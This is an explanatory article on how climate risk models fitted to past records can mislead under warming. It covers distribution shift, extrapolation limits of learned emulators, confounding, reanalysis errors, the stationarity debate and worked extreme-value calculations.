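# The reliability of climate risk models trained on past records

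## Background: how climate risk is estimated from past records

Climate risk models estimate how often floods, heatwaves and storms will strike a place and how much harm they will do. Engineers and planners use these estimates to decide how high to build a levee, how wide to make a storm drain or how much cooling a hospital needs. Nearly all of these models are based on past records. They range from a probability curve fitted to a few decades of readings from a single river gauge to machine-learning systems trained on a reconstruction of the whole planet's weather.

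The climate that produced those records is changing. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) estimates that by 2025 human activity had warmed the planet 1.37 °C above its 1850–1900 average and was adding about 0.27 °C per decade. If that pace holds, the planet will warm by well over another degree during the fifty-year life of a drain that opens today.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

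The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses the word "risk" for the potential for adverse consequences to people or ecosystems. It attributes climate risks to the interaction of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. *Annex I*, the glossary to its sixth assessment, defines a hazard as a physical event or trend that may cause harm, such as a flood. Exposure is the presence of people, buildings, livelihoods or species in places the hazard could reach. Vulnerability is how prone they are to harm when it does.

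*The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020), a guidance note for the panel's authors, uses floods to show how risk depends on hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is the frequency and size of floods. Exposure depends on the terrain and what people have built there, and vulnerability on factors such as how well flood defences are maintained and whether people are warned. If a river floods more often, the hazard has grown, but the damage could still fall if people have moved away or built protection. So an author who has looked only at flood frequency should not write that climate change increases flood risk. Other fields use "risk" more loosely. In finance, as Reisinger and colleagues point out, studies of "physical risk" often look only at changes in the hazard.

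Hazard is the main subject here because it is the part of risk that modellers fit to climate records. To estimate the risk, a planner who knows the odds of a flood still has to find out who lives in its path and what condition their houses are in.

### Records and models

The oldest data are station records, the readings from a thermometer, a rain gauge or a streamgage (a point on a river where instruments log the water's height and flow). To estimate flood probabilities, hydrologists take the highest flow of each year at one gauge and fit a probability curve to those yearly peaks. They need at least ten years of data and have more confidence in thirty, according to *Floods*, a public explainer from the US Geological Survey. Both figures are far below a hundred, so the 100-year flood is usually an extrapolation, read from the part of the curve beyond the last data point. This would be true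 even in a perfectly steady climate. Good stations are also scarce. Forster et al. cite an estimate that only 13.4% of the world's land meets the World Meteorological Organization's requirements for monitoring annual rainfall.

A reanalysis fills gaps in the observations by blending them with a physics-based model to produce a gridded reconstruction of past weather. Its makers run a short forecast, correct it with whatever observations exist for that time, and start the next forecast from the corrected state, repeating this through the decades. Most learned models train on ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). According to ECMWF, ERA5 provides hourly data from January 1940 to the present, on a 31 km grid with 137 levels from the ground up to 80 km. ECMWF (2020) explains that a reanalysis uses the same forecasting model and blending method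 throughout, which keeps software upgrades from showing up as changes in the climate.

The observations used in ERA5 change over time, though. In the early 1940s they were only surface readings, mostly from the northern hemisphere. Measurements from higher in the atmosphere were added in the middle of that decade, and large numbers of satellite measurements only at the end of the 1970s. Hans Hersbach of ECMWF warns in the Climate Data Guide's *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis* that such changes can produce false trends. The worst cases are in the upper stratosphere, far above the weather, but he also notes remaining jumps in humidity over the oceans from the 1990s, when a new kind of satellite instrument came into use. A model trained on ERA5 therefore learns from a mixture of measurement and physics whose proportions shift over the decades.

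Physics-based models, such as those used in reanalysis, solve equations for motion, heat and moisture and approximate processes too small for their grid. They are the main tool for projecting future climates because scientists can run them with far more carbon dioxide than the air has held during the instrumental record. They need a lot of computing power, which limits the number of runs.

A learned model's behaviour comes from fitting to data, not from physical equations written into it. In *Experts*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief (Tandon, 2026), Doug McNeall of the UK Met Office explains that a learned weather model learns from large volumes of past weather to predict the next few hours, then takes each prediction as the starting point for the next, out to two weeks. This needs far less computing power than a physics-based forecast. William Collins of the University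 of East Anglia adds that learned systems now compete with the world's leading physics-based ones, and ECMWF issues forecasts from both. Both men see climate as a different matter. Forecasters can soon check a weather forecast against observations, but they cannot yet check a climate projection for 2070.

An emulator is a learned model that reproduces the behaviour of the atmosphere, or of a physics-based model, using much less computing power. (The IPCC uses "emulation" more widely, for any simpler stand-in for a complex model.) Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?*, note that an emulator of a physics-based model also reproduces that model's biases. An emulator trained only on reanalysis is limited in a different way, because it learns only from weather that has already happened. Hybrid models combine physical equations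 for some processes with learned components for others.

Applied climate researchers use emulators much less than the interest in them would suggest. Schmidt and colleagues found that, of the 60 papers that had cited ACE2, a prominent emulator of the atmosphere, by June 2026, two had put it to a concrete practical use.

### The 100-year level

Planners often want a hazard estimate to give a single level that a river or the temperature will rarely exceed. The annual exceedance probability is the chance of exceeding a given level in any one year. The return period is one divided by that probability, so a flood with a 1% chance each year is a 100-year flood, and one with a 10% chance is a 10-year flood. Hydrologists dislike the phrase "100-year flood" because it suggests that such floods come on a schedule. A river can have two in successive years, and the first does not make the second less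 likely. The 1% level has no special physical significance. American officials chose it as a compromise between protecting the public and regulating too strictly, according to USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*.

Estimating future probabilities directly from past records requires assuming stationarity, which means that the probability distribution of a natural variable, such as yearly peak river flow, does not change over time. The flow itself can still vary widely from year to year. Under stationarity, every year on record is a draw from the same distribution as next year, so a longer record gives a better estimate. Whether engineers should still assume stationarity is disputed.

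A small rise in the mean can make extreme heat much more likely. Suppose the hottest day of the year at a station follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 35 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The 100-year level, which has a 1% chance of being exceeded each year, is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, or about 39.7 °C. If the climate warms by 1 °C and the spread stays the same, that level is only 1.83 standard deviations above the new mean, and the yearly chance of exceeding it rises to about 3.4%. With 2 °C of warming, the chance is about 9.2%.

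For a building, the chance of an exceedance over its lifetime matters more than the annual chance. If the years are independent and each has probability *p* of an exceedance, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to 30 years.

| Warming | Yearly chance of passing 39.7 °C | Return period of 39.7 °C | Chance of passing it at least once in 30 years | New 100-year level |
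|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 100 years | 26% | 39.7 °C |
| 1 °C | 3.4% | about 30 years | 64% | 40.7 °C |
| 2 °C | 9.2% | about 11 years | 94% | 41.7 °C |

These 30-year figures are for warming that is complete on the first day. If 1 °C of warming instead arrives evenly over the thirty years, the chance is about 45%, and the building's annual exceedance probability changes each year.

The normal curve is a simplification. Statisticians usually fit yearly maxima with curves designed for extremes, whose upper tails can be shorter or longer, and these would give different percentages. But whatever the curve, shifting the whole distribution upwards never makes a fixed level less likely to be exceeded.

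The size of the shift is also plausible. Forster et al. find that the hottest day of the year, averaged over all land except Antarctica, was 1.92 °C warmer in 2016–2025 than in 1850–1900, and 0.49 °C warmer than in 2006–2015. The average can change by a similar amount from one year to the next, and was 0.54 °C lower in 2025 than in 2024. Climate scientists use the term internal variability for natural swings like this that happen without any outside influence. These swings make a real shift hard to detect in a short record from one station.

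### Two kinds of shift

Machine-learning researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the data a model was fitted to and the data people use it on. Let X stand for the model's inputs and Y for the outcome it predicts. In a river model, X might be rainfall and soil wetness, and Y the peak flow. P(X) describes how often each combination of inputs occurs, and P(Y|X) describes how likely each outcome is given the inputs. Their product is the probability of each combination of inputs and outcome, so if that probability changes, at least one of the two has changed.

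In an input shift, also called covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, heavy storms may come more often while a given storm on given soil still produces the same flood. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of safety methods, gives the example of a vision system trained on daytime pictures and used at night. In a relationship shift, also called concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. If someone dams the river or paves the valley, the same storm produces a different flood. A model can stay accurate after an input shift if it has learned the relationship well over a wide enough range, but after a relationship shift even a perfect fit to the old data gives wrong answers.

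Warming has already shifted the inputs to models trained on past records. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) divided the years 1979–2025 into five periods and compared each later period with 1979–1988, using global monthly averages of temperature, rainfall, water vapour and a measure of air pressure aloft from ERA5. The evidence that the distributions differed from the baseline was stronger for later periods. They argue that the mix of inputs changes but the laws of physics are the same in every season and every future climate.

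That argument is good for a model whose inputs describe the atmosphere completely, but weaker for a model with gaps. Fries, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *FLUXtrapolation*, studied such a case with data from 207 towers that measure the exchange of carbon and water between ecosystems and the air. They set three tasks: predicting later years at known sites, predicting randomly chosen new sites, and predicting the 40 hottest sites from the cooler ones. The input shift grew in that order, but the relationship shift did not. For evapotranspiration, the water that soil and plants lose to the air, the relationship shift was pronounced for later years at the same sites and smaller for the random new ones. Fries and colleagues point to drivers missing from the inputs, such as soil properties. Without these drivers, two situations can look identical in the data but differ on the ground, so the relationship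 can shift even though the physics has not changed.

The kind of shift depends partly on which inputs the modeller chose. The bell curve in the temperature example has no inputs, so warming moves the distribution of Y. If the modeller adds global temperature as an input, the same warming becomes an input shift, and the link between global temperature and local heat may stay the same.

The distinction between a change in inputs and a change in the relationship cannot be clearly drawn outside the range of the record. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) explains formally that when new inputs fall outside the training data, those data do not determine what the old relationship was there, so a change in it has no definite meaning. Fries and colleagues measured relationship shift only where the old and new inputs overlapped. The belief that the old relationship still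 holds on a day hotter than any in the record must therefore come from physics or from assumption.

Some people who estimate climate risk from past records assume a fixed distribution and accept its errors, while others fit a trend to it. Many developers of machine-learning models trust that what their models learn from past weather will carry over to a warmer climate. Their critics want physical equations inside the model or simulated futures in its training data. Some planners prefer to choose defences for which a wrong estimate would do little harm.

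## How a changing record misleads a fitted model

People who disagree about how to use past records often have different errors in mind. A fitted model can go wrong because new conditions fall outside the range of its data, or because the relationship it was fitted to has changed. It may rely on a proxy instead of the real cause. The record may be too short to separate a trend from chance, and the instruments that produced it may have changed. These errors can occur together, but they need different remedies, and a longer record fixes only some of them.

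### Inputs beyond the range of the record

The problem is clearest in a decision tree, which provably cannot predict an outcome higher than any in its training data. The tree sorts its training examples into small groups, called leaves, using a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as whether the air 1.5 km up is warmer than 20 °C. Its prediction for a new day is the average outcome of the training days in the leaf where that day lands, and an average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it. If the hottest afternoon in the training data reached 41 °C, the tree will never predict more than 41 °C, however hot the air above becomes. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, so it has the same ceiling.

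O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018), in *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection*, trained a random forest to replace the part of a simplified climate model that handles convection, the rising of warm, moist air that produces storms. A forest trained in a climate averaging about 15 °C could not reproduce the change to one averaging about 22 °C, because its training data included no air like that in the warmer tropics. A forest trained only in the warm climate worked in both climates, because the middle latitudes of the warm climate resembled the tropics of the cooler one.

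A random forest's inability to predict values outside its training range can be useful. Its predictions are averages of physically possible outcomes, so they conserve energy and never give negative rainfall. *Model calibration using ESEm v1.0.0* (2021), which describes a software package for building emulators, counts the inability to extrapolate among the main attractions of random forests. This property suits a component that must not destabilize a simulation, but it is a poor one in a tool for estimating the 100-year temperature of 2070.

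Neural networks have no such ceiling. Their behaviour beyond the data depends on the activation function, which each unit in the network applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. A common one, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Adding many such functions produces a line with a finite number of bends, which is straight after the last bend. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the predictions of a two-layer ReLU network quickly become linear outside the training range, so the network can match only relationships that are nearly linear there. Networks that use tanh, an S-shaped function, level off to a constant, according to *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022).

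Smoother modern activation functions, such as GELU, are harder to reason about. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured a GELU network that diverged on both sides, although a single GELU unit flattens on one side and rises on the other. In all these cases, the modeller's choice of curve, not the atmosphere, determines the form of the prediction for a day hotter than any on record.

*A critical view on the suitability of machine learning techniques* (Hernanz, García-Valero and colleagues, 2022) gives an idea of the size of the error. Using data for 1980–2016, it compares ordinary linear regression with two neural networks and support vector regression, another machine-learning method, for estimating daily maximum temperature at 16,156 points in Spain from the temperature about 1.5 km up. It tests each method twice, first with the days divided at random between training and testing, then with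 training on the cooler 60% of days and testing on the warmer 40%. The table gives each method's typical (root-mean-square) error.

| Method | Random division of days | Trained on cooler days, tested on warmer days |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 2.58 °C | 3.29 °C |
| Neural network with ReLU units | 2.51 °C | 6.06 °C |
| Neural network with S-shaped (logistic) units | 2.49 °C | 7.66 °C |
| Support vector regression | 2.51 °C | 5.52 °C |

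On days like those in the training data, the machine-learning methods were slightly better, and those scores gave no indication of how they would perform on the warm days. The test is harsher than climate change, though, because the old and new days would still overlap under any plausible warming. Hernanz and colleagues also tried a milder test, shifting the inputs upwards by one standard deviation. Errors grew by up to 19% for the ReLU network, 63% for the logistic network and 147% for support vector regression. But they had no observations for the shifted days and used a straight-line extrapolation as the truth, which favours any method that extrapolates in straight lines.

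### A relationship that changes

Snow can reduce how much of a storm's water reaches a river at once. Suppose a January storm brings 60 mm of precipitation to a mountain basin, and two-thirds of the basin is below freezing. About 40 mm stays on the slopes as snow until spring, and the river receives at most 20 mm at once. If the same storm arrives when the whole basin is above freezing, the river may receive nearly all 60 mm, plus some melt from snow already on the ground. A model that predicts flow from precipitation alone, fitted to the cold winters, would then underestimate the flow by a factor of three or more.

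Adding temperature to the inputs would help a model account for snow loss if the record contains enough warm winter storms. It would not help with a new dam, because the years before construction contain no information about how the dam's operators will release water. Records from before a valley is paved likewise don't show how water will run off afterward. Planners can adjust for dams and paving by hand because they know when the work took place, but snow loss is gradual and has no such date.

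Missing inputs, which Fries and colleagues pointed to in their ecosystem data, may also have contributed to the errors in the Spanish experiment. Errors on warm days grew far more in some regions than in others, and the worst regions included some of the country's main valleys, where winter fog is common. Fog can keep temperatures near the ground low while the air 1.5 km up stays mild, so the relationship between the two temperatures may differ between foggy and clear days. A model trained on cool days would then apply a winter relationship in summer. Hernanz and colleagues suggested fog as a possible explanation but did not test it.

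Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* that a new emissions pathway changes both a model's inputs and their relationship to the climate. This is plausible for the models they studied, which predict temperature and rainfall from only four gases and particles, including carbon dioxide. Because the oceans warm slowly, the planet is cooler at a given carbon dioxide level if emissions reach that level quickly, so the four inputs alone do not determine the outcome.

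### Stand-in variables

Many learned models of the atmosphere do not simulate the ocean, so their users supply the observed sea surface temperature. Some users also supply the carbon dioxide concentration, since the gas causes much of the warming. But because its yearly average has risen throughout the training record, each yearly value identifies a single year, and a flexible model can use it to recall that year's weather.

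This worry led the organisers of the AI Model Intercomparison Project, a common test of eight learned and hybrid models, to bar carbon dioxide from the inputs. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) explain in *AIMIP Phase 1* that because carbon dioxide rises steadily, a model could use it to learn the dates of individual events such as major El Niños, the warmings of the tropical Pacific that recur every few years. Such a model would score well on its training years, but the carbon dioxide concentration in 2035 would match none of the dates it had learned.

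Removing the gas as an input reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, note that sea surface temperature poses a weaker version of the same risk, because its trend is small compared with its seasonal and year-to-year swings. The pattern of warm and cool water in a given month can also reveal the date. Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, found an apparent case of this in cBottle-1.3, an NVIDIA model that generates snapshots of the atmosphere from sea temperatures and the date.

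Baxter and colleagues looked at the quasi-biennial oscillation, a reversal of the winds high above the equator that repeats about every two years. It arises within the atmosphere and is not driven by sea temperatures, which the model takes as input. cBottle-1.3 still matched its timing almost perfectly from 1980 to 2014, with a correlation of 0.98 against ERA5. For 2015–2024, after the training period, the correlation was −0.1. Baxter and colleagues infer that the model had memorised the winds that went with each sea pattern in its training data. Memorising did less damage to the model's land temperatures, which the sea largely controls. They still followed year-to-year changes after 2014, although they were too cold on average.

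A stand-in can mislead even a model that memorises nothing. Suppose that over a record the sea surface warms by 0.6 K, carbon dioxide rises by 60 parts per million (ppm) and the land warms by 1.0 K. (A difference of 1 K is the same as a difference of 1 °C.) Let the model be

land warming = *a* × sea warming + *b* × carbon dioxide rise.

To fit the record, the coefficients must satisfy 0.6*a* + 60*b* = 1.0. This single equation has two unknowns, so infinitely many pairs satisfy it. In one model, the sea accounts for the whole change, with *a* = 1.67 and *b* = 0. In another, the gas does, with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1/60 K per ppm. Both fit the total, and if the sea and the gas rose in proportion, the two models also match each other in every year of the record.

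If the sea warms by 2 K while the gas stays fixed, the sea-based model predicts 1.67 × 2, or 3.3 K of land warming, and the gas-based model predicts none. A model that attributes half the recorded land warming to each predicts about 1.7 K. Comparing the models with the original record can't show which is right, a problem statisticians call confounding.

Sea temperatures vary from year to year while carbon dioxide rises smoothly, which gives a fitted model some information for separating their effects. That information was evidently not enough for ACE2-ERA5, a version of the ACE2 emulator trained on ERA5. When Baxter and colleagues held carbon dioxide fixed and let the sea warm as observed, the emulator's land warming disappeared, whereas physics-based models in a similar experiment kept about two-thirds of theirs.

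Leaving carbon dioxide out of the inputs produces the opposite mistake, because the fit can then attribute the gas's direct effects to sea temperature. Most of the models that Baxter and colleagues examined simulate cooling in the lower stratosphere. Changes in carbon dioxide and ozone caused that cooling in the real atmosphere, but neither was among the models' inputs. The models get the trend right only as long as sea temperature and carbon dioxide keep changing together as they did in the record. If emissions stopped, carbon dioxide would begin to fall while the sea stayed warm.

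Yermakov and colleagues randomly hid up to 20 inputs at a time while training an emulator, to make it less dependent on any one of them. This clearly reduced the error in the emulator's warming trend for 2015–2024, from 0.28 K per decade too low to 0.18 K, but the emulator still missed much of the warming.

Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, addressed the cause instead. They ran a physics-based model with the sea warming by 1 K a year and the carbon dioxide concentration jumping to a new random value every 30 days, then added the output to an emulator's training data. The new emulator closely matched the physics-based model when the sea was 4 K warmer and carbon dioxide followed its historical path. Emulators trained on the same number of simulated years without any of these runs did markedly worse in the harder tests,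 so the improvement came from the variety of the data. The new emulator used 90 years of simulation, fewer than the 120 and 132 years used for two earlier versions. Nobody can run such an experiment on the real atmosphere, so an emulator trained only on observations cannot be improved this way.

### Short records

The same forcing could have produced a different sequence of El Niños, droughts and heatwaves. Climate modellers can see how different by running one model many times from slightly altered starting points, but the real atmosphere has only one run. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) describes the ERA5 reanalysis as "just one realization of internal variability".

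Suppose the earlier station, where the hottest day of the year varies with a standard deviation of 2 °C, warms at the global pace of 0.27 °C per decade. In a thirty-year record, the true difference between the first ten years and the last ten is 0.54 °C. But chance gives the measured difference a standard deviation of 0.89 °C, so the later decade will look cooler about 27% of the time. Just as often, the apparent warming will be more than double the true figure. With sixty years of readings, and a comparison of the first twenty with the last twenty, the chance of apparent cooling drops to about 4%. These figures assume that each year is independent of the one before. Natural swings that last for years make such errors more likely, which is one reason statisticians disagree over fitting trends to short records.

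A large volume of data can make a record seem longer than it is. The 36 training years of the AI Model Intercomparison Project contain more than 50,000 six-hourly snapshots of the globe, but only a limited number of El Niños and one long warming trend. Agana Navarro and colleagues cite a criticism that learned climate emulators may fit internal variability too closely and so perform somewhat worse than simpler linear models.

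A ten-year record can be too short to show reliably how temperatures respond to El Niño. Henn and colleagues found that ERA5's temperature responses over land outside the tropics were larger in the ten test years than in the training period. They attributed the difference to the test period being short relative to the usual gap between El Niños. A model fitted to those ten years alone could have learned a link between the Pacific and distant land that was mostly coincidence.

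### Changing measurements

If a weather station moves from a town centre to an airfield outside it, it will usually record cooler nights. Climatologists call such a break in the record an inhomogeneity. Unless somebody corrects for the move, a fitted model will treat the drop as a change in the climate.

The false trends that Hersbach warns of in ERA5 can arise even when every instrument works well. ERA5 used about 0.75 million observations a day in 1979 and about 24 million by 2019, according to *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (Christensen, Barker and colleagues, 2026). The reanalysis stays close to its own short forecast where observations are few, and moves closer to the measurements as observations are added. If the forecast model runs slightly warm in some region, the reanalysis will show that region cooling when new satellites are added, even though the weather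 there has not changed.

Christensen and colleagues found an error in ERA5 while studying the errors of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's learned weather model. On some mornings, GraphCast's six-hour forecasts were as much as 5 °C colder than ERA5 over an area roughly 1,000 km across, centred on Addis Ababa. ECMWF's own short forecasts agreed with GraphCast. ERA5 was too warm because some station reports from the region belonged to a different time of day. ECMWF's software discards readings that differ from its forecast by more than 7.5 °C, which usually removed these reports, but sometimes they got through. Only 20 to 30 readings typically cover the region, so the bad ones could make ERA5 too warm across the whole area.

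The fault can distort trends because its frequency varied. It affected 8.0% of 06:00 UTC maps in 1980, 0.5% in 2000 and 7.2% in 2014–2016, and each case added roughly 1.5 °C or more to the regional average. Comparing Ethiopian mornings in 2000 with those in 2014–2016 would therefore show roughly 0.1 °C or more of false warming, while a comparison starting in 1980 would show almost none. GraphCast, which was trained on the faulty data, was largely unaffected by the false readings and lost only a little accuracy over the region. A fitted model can average away random, intermittent errors more easily than a slow drift.

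Tropical humidity may be an example of such a drift. In ERA5, the air about 1.5 km above the tropical oceans dries until the early 1990s and then becomes moister. Physics-based models show a steady increase in humidity, and other reanalyses do not agree with ERA5 on the drying. Baxter and colleagues describe the early decrease as potentially spurious. The learned models they tested did not reproduce it, even though it was in their training data. If the drying is an artefact, a test against ERA5 would wrongly count this as an error.

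### What more data would cure

A longer record of the same kind is a good way to reduce error from internal variability, because chance swings average out, but it does much less to reduce the other errors. More years within the old temperature range improve the fit only inside that range. Each record-breaking summer extends the range, but the data will always lag behind the climate that a drain built to last fifty years has to handle. Extra years from before a dam was built make the estimate more precise but don't correct its bias, so a short record from after the change may be more useful than a long one from before it.

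Another decade in which sea level and carbon dioxide rise together does little to help a model separate their effects. That requires data in which the two vary independently, which have to come from physics or simulation. Similarly, more readings from a faulty station repeat its error, while a second instrument or a different reanalysis might reveal it. In both cases, the calculated uncertainty usually shrinks as the record grows, whether or not the error does.

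## Should the statistics assume a fixed or a changing climate?

In 2008 P. C. D. Milly of the US Geological Survey and six colleagues wrote in the journal *Science* that "stationarity is dead" and that water planners should stop using it as their default assumption. Several hydrologists and statisticians objected, and Milly, Betancourt and colleagues replied in *On Critiques of 'Stationarity is Dead'* (2015). The dispute is partly about what "stationarity" means and partly about what an engineer should do with a record that seems to show a trend.

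### The case for dropping the assumption

Milly and colleagues base their argument on physics rather than river records. Warming changes how much water the air can hold, how much precipitation falls as snow and where storms travel, so they expect river flows to change too. Hydrologists had dealt with changing rivers before, such as when a city paved a valley, and could check their forecasts against other paved valleys. They can't check a forecast of greenhouse warming this way because there is no second Earth to compare.

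In a simplified form of their model, the flow in year *t* is

flow(*t*) = *m*(*t*) + *s*(*t*) × *z*(*t*),

where *z* is random variation whose probabilities never change, while human influence moves the average *m* and the spread *s*. The flow is then nonstationary even though *z* is stationary. Matalas (2012), in *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity*, had objected that a series with a trend can still contain a stationary random part, so that stationarity remains "alive and well". Milly and colleagues accept the point about the random part. Their claim was about the flow itself, which is what planners design for.

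Milly and colleagues warn that a planner who acts only on a statistically significant trend risks a type II error, which means failing to detect a trend that exists. The effect of warming on a river may be too small to distinguish from natural swings today and still grow large during the decades a dam is in use. They treat climate projections as samples of possible futures rather than as forecasts, with errors that planners must estimate.

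### Change without nonstationarity

The critics reply that a river can change a great deal while its probabilities stay the same. Koutsoyiannis shows this with an artificial series in *Hurst-Kolmogorov dynamics and uncertainty*. The series stays at one level for 50 steps on average, then jumps to a new level drawn at random from a fixed bell curve, with a little noise added at every step. In the first 100 steps, the local average appears to shift permanently from 1.8 to 3.5. Over 1,000 steps, that jump is one of many. The rule that generates the series never changes, so the process is stationary.

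The unexplained variance is 0.04 if an analyst treats the sequence of levels as a known function of time, and 0.38, almost ten times as large, if the analyst treats the levels as random. If nobody can predict the next level, the smaller figure understates the uncertainty. This is why the hydrologist Koutsoyiannis thinks that careless claims of nonstationarity make planners underestimate risk.

He sets three conditions for such a claim: a causal relationship, a quantitative model that gives the change as a function of time, and reason to believe the model will apply in the future. A new dam can meet all three. *Negligent killing of scientific concepts* (Koutsoyiannis and Montanari, 2015) recommends "stationarizing" the record in such cases. The engineer calculates what the old flows would have been with the dam in place, then fits a fixed curve to the adjusted record.

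Koutsoyiannis argues that greenhouse warming fails these conditions because climate models cannot give credible predictions, even of temperature. That is too harsh for heat, because the cause of the warming is known and the hottest day of the year over land has warmed along with the planet. His objection is much stronger for the yearly peak flow of a single river, which changes in rainfall, snow and soil wetness can affect in opposite directions. Milly and colleagues themselves call the combination of climate and hydrological models uncertain and insufficiently tested.

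### Persistence

Persistence is the tendency of high years to follow high years and low years to follow low ones. In long-term persistence, these clusters occur at every time scale, so whole decades and centuries run high or low. The engineer Harold Hurst described it in 1951 from records of the Nile and other natural series. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, while studying turbulence, had already developed a model that fits it, so Koutsoyiannis calls it Hurst-Kolmogorov behaviour.

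If years are independent and have a standard deviation σ, the average of *n* years has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*. Under Hurst-Kolmogorov behaviour it is

σ / *n*^(1 − *H*),

where *H*, the Hurst coefficient, is 0.5 for independent years and approaches 1 as persistence grows. Koutsoyiannis estimates *H* at 0.89 for 663 yearly minimum levels of the Nile, measured from the 7th to the 13th century. With *H* = 0.9, the average of a hundred-year record has a standard error of 0.63σ, compared with 0.10σ for independent years. The century of data fixes the average no better than two or three independent years would. The record also understates the spread by about 22%, because even a hundred years is too short to contain the longest swings.

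Koutsoyiannis studied the Boeoticos Kephisos, one of the rivers that supply Athens with water. Its flow had been falling for decades when a drought began in 1988, and over the next seven years it averaged 44% of its earlier mean. If years were independent, the river's lowest ten-year average would have a return period of about 100,000 years. With the value of *H* he fitted to the river, 0.79, the return period is 270 years. He also extended the downward trend into the future. The line reached zero flow by 2050, and the standard deviation fell from 70 mm to 55 mm because the trend accounted for part of the past variation. A planner who relied on this projection would have expected the river to dry up, with less uncertainty than in a forecast without the trend.

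Trend tests that ignore persistence also greatly overstate the significance of trends, as Cohn and Lins (2005) showed with simulations in *Nature's style*. Lins and Cohn later gave an example in *Workshop on Nonstationarity, Hydrologic Frequency Analysis, and Water Management*, the proceedings edited by Olsen, Kiang and Waskom (2010). They applied several tests to the average temperature of the northern hemisphere from 1856 to 2004, and all gave a warming of between 0.45 and 0.53 °C per century. The *p*-value, the probability of a trend at least that strong if there were no real one, was about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ for a test that assumes independent years and 7% for a test that allows for long-term persistence.

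The 7% figure is a poor reason to doubt human-caused warming. The test uses no information about carbon dioxide, and a persistence model fitted to a record that contains a forced trend can count part of that trend as natural variation. The example does show that a temperature series alone cannot establish whether a trend is forced or natural, and flood records are noisier. The blogger jfleck (2009), in *If Stationarity Dies, How Will We Know?*, quotes Gabriele Villarini and colleagues, who tested peak flows in 50 US rivers and found it "easier to proclaim the demise of stationarity" than to prove it from such data.

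The choice of dates also affects the trend. Lins and Cohn cite a study of Alaska, where temperatures in most regions drifted slightly downwards before 1976 and again after 1977. In between, they jumped by 3 °C, probably because of a natural shift in the Pacific. A record that spans the jump shows warming, even though the records on either side of it show cooling. Griffin, Vesuviano and Stewart (2019), in *Have trends changed over time?*, raise the same concern about British peak flows, because the fitted parameters depend on the period of observation.

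### Extreme value curves, fixed and changing

The usual curve for yearly maxima is the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, which theory derives as the limiting form for the largest of many values. The probability that the year's maximum *Y* is no higher than *y* is

P(*Y* ≤ *y*) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(*y* − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }.

In a GEV, the location μ sets where the curve sits and the scale σ sets how widely it spreads, though σ is not quite the standard deviation. The shape ξ controls the upper tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is long and has no upper limit. If ξ is negative, the curve stops at a maximum of μ − σ/ξ, and the fitted model gives any higher value a probability of zero.

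A curve with μ = 34.2 °C, σ = 1.9 °C and ξ = −0.2 has almost the same mean and standard deviation as the station in the earlier example (35 °C and 2 °C). Its 100-year level is 39.9 °C and its upper limit is 43.7 °C, so a day of 44 °C is impossible. If ξ is −0.1 instead, the limit rises to 53.2 °C and 44 °C becomes a 1,400-year event. A few decades of yearly maxima are rarely enough to tell these two shapes apart.

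To let the climate change, statisticians make the parameters depend on something that moves with time. A common choice is

μ(*t*) = μ₀ + α*G*(*t*),

where *G* is global mean temperature and α is the number of degrees by which the local extreme warms for each degree of global warming. Some models also let σ change, but most hold ξ constant because it is so hard to estimate. Using *G* in place of the calendar year ties the trend to a cause, which goes some way to meeting Koutsoyiannis's conditions. It also lets a planner ask about a world of 2 °C without saying when it will arrive.

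If the location parameter μ rises by 1 °C and the other parameters stay the same, the annual chance of exceeding 39.9 °C rises from 1% to about 3.2%, and the upper limit rises to 44.7 °C. A 44 °C day becomes possible, but the model gives it a return period of 460,000 years. Raising μ alone therefore makes moderate extremes much more common but adds little to the chance of a far outlier.

### What a return period means when probabilities change

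With a fixed curve, the 100-year level is both the level that takes 100 years on average to be exceeded and the level exceeded once per century on average. When the probabilities change, both definitions remain valid but give different numbers. At the station with the bell curve, the 100-year level was 39.7 °C. If the mean warms steadily by 1 °C every thirty years, the average wait until that level is first exceeded is roughly 34 years, while the period with one expected exceedance is roughly 40 years.

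Mondal (2015) compared four ways of setting a design level for peak flows in the delta of India's Krishna River: the annual probability, the waiting time, the number of events and the probability of failure. The last is the easiest to interpret. It is the lifetime risk from the earlier table, but with a yearly chance *p*(*t*) that can change, so over a design life of *n* years it is

1 − [1 − *p*(1)] × [1 − *p*(2)] × … × [1 − *p*(*n*)].

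A planner can set the thirty-year risk and calculate the design level from it. If the climate warms by 1 °C over the thirty years, the design level has to rise from 39.7 °C to about 40.2 °C to keep the risk at 26%, its value in a steady climate.

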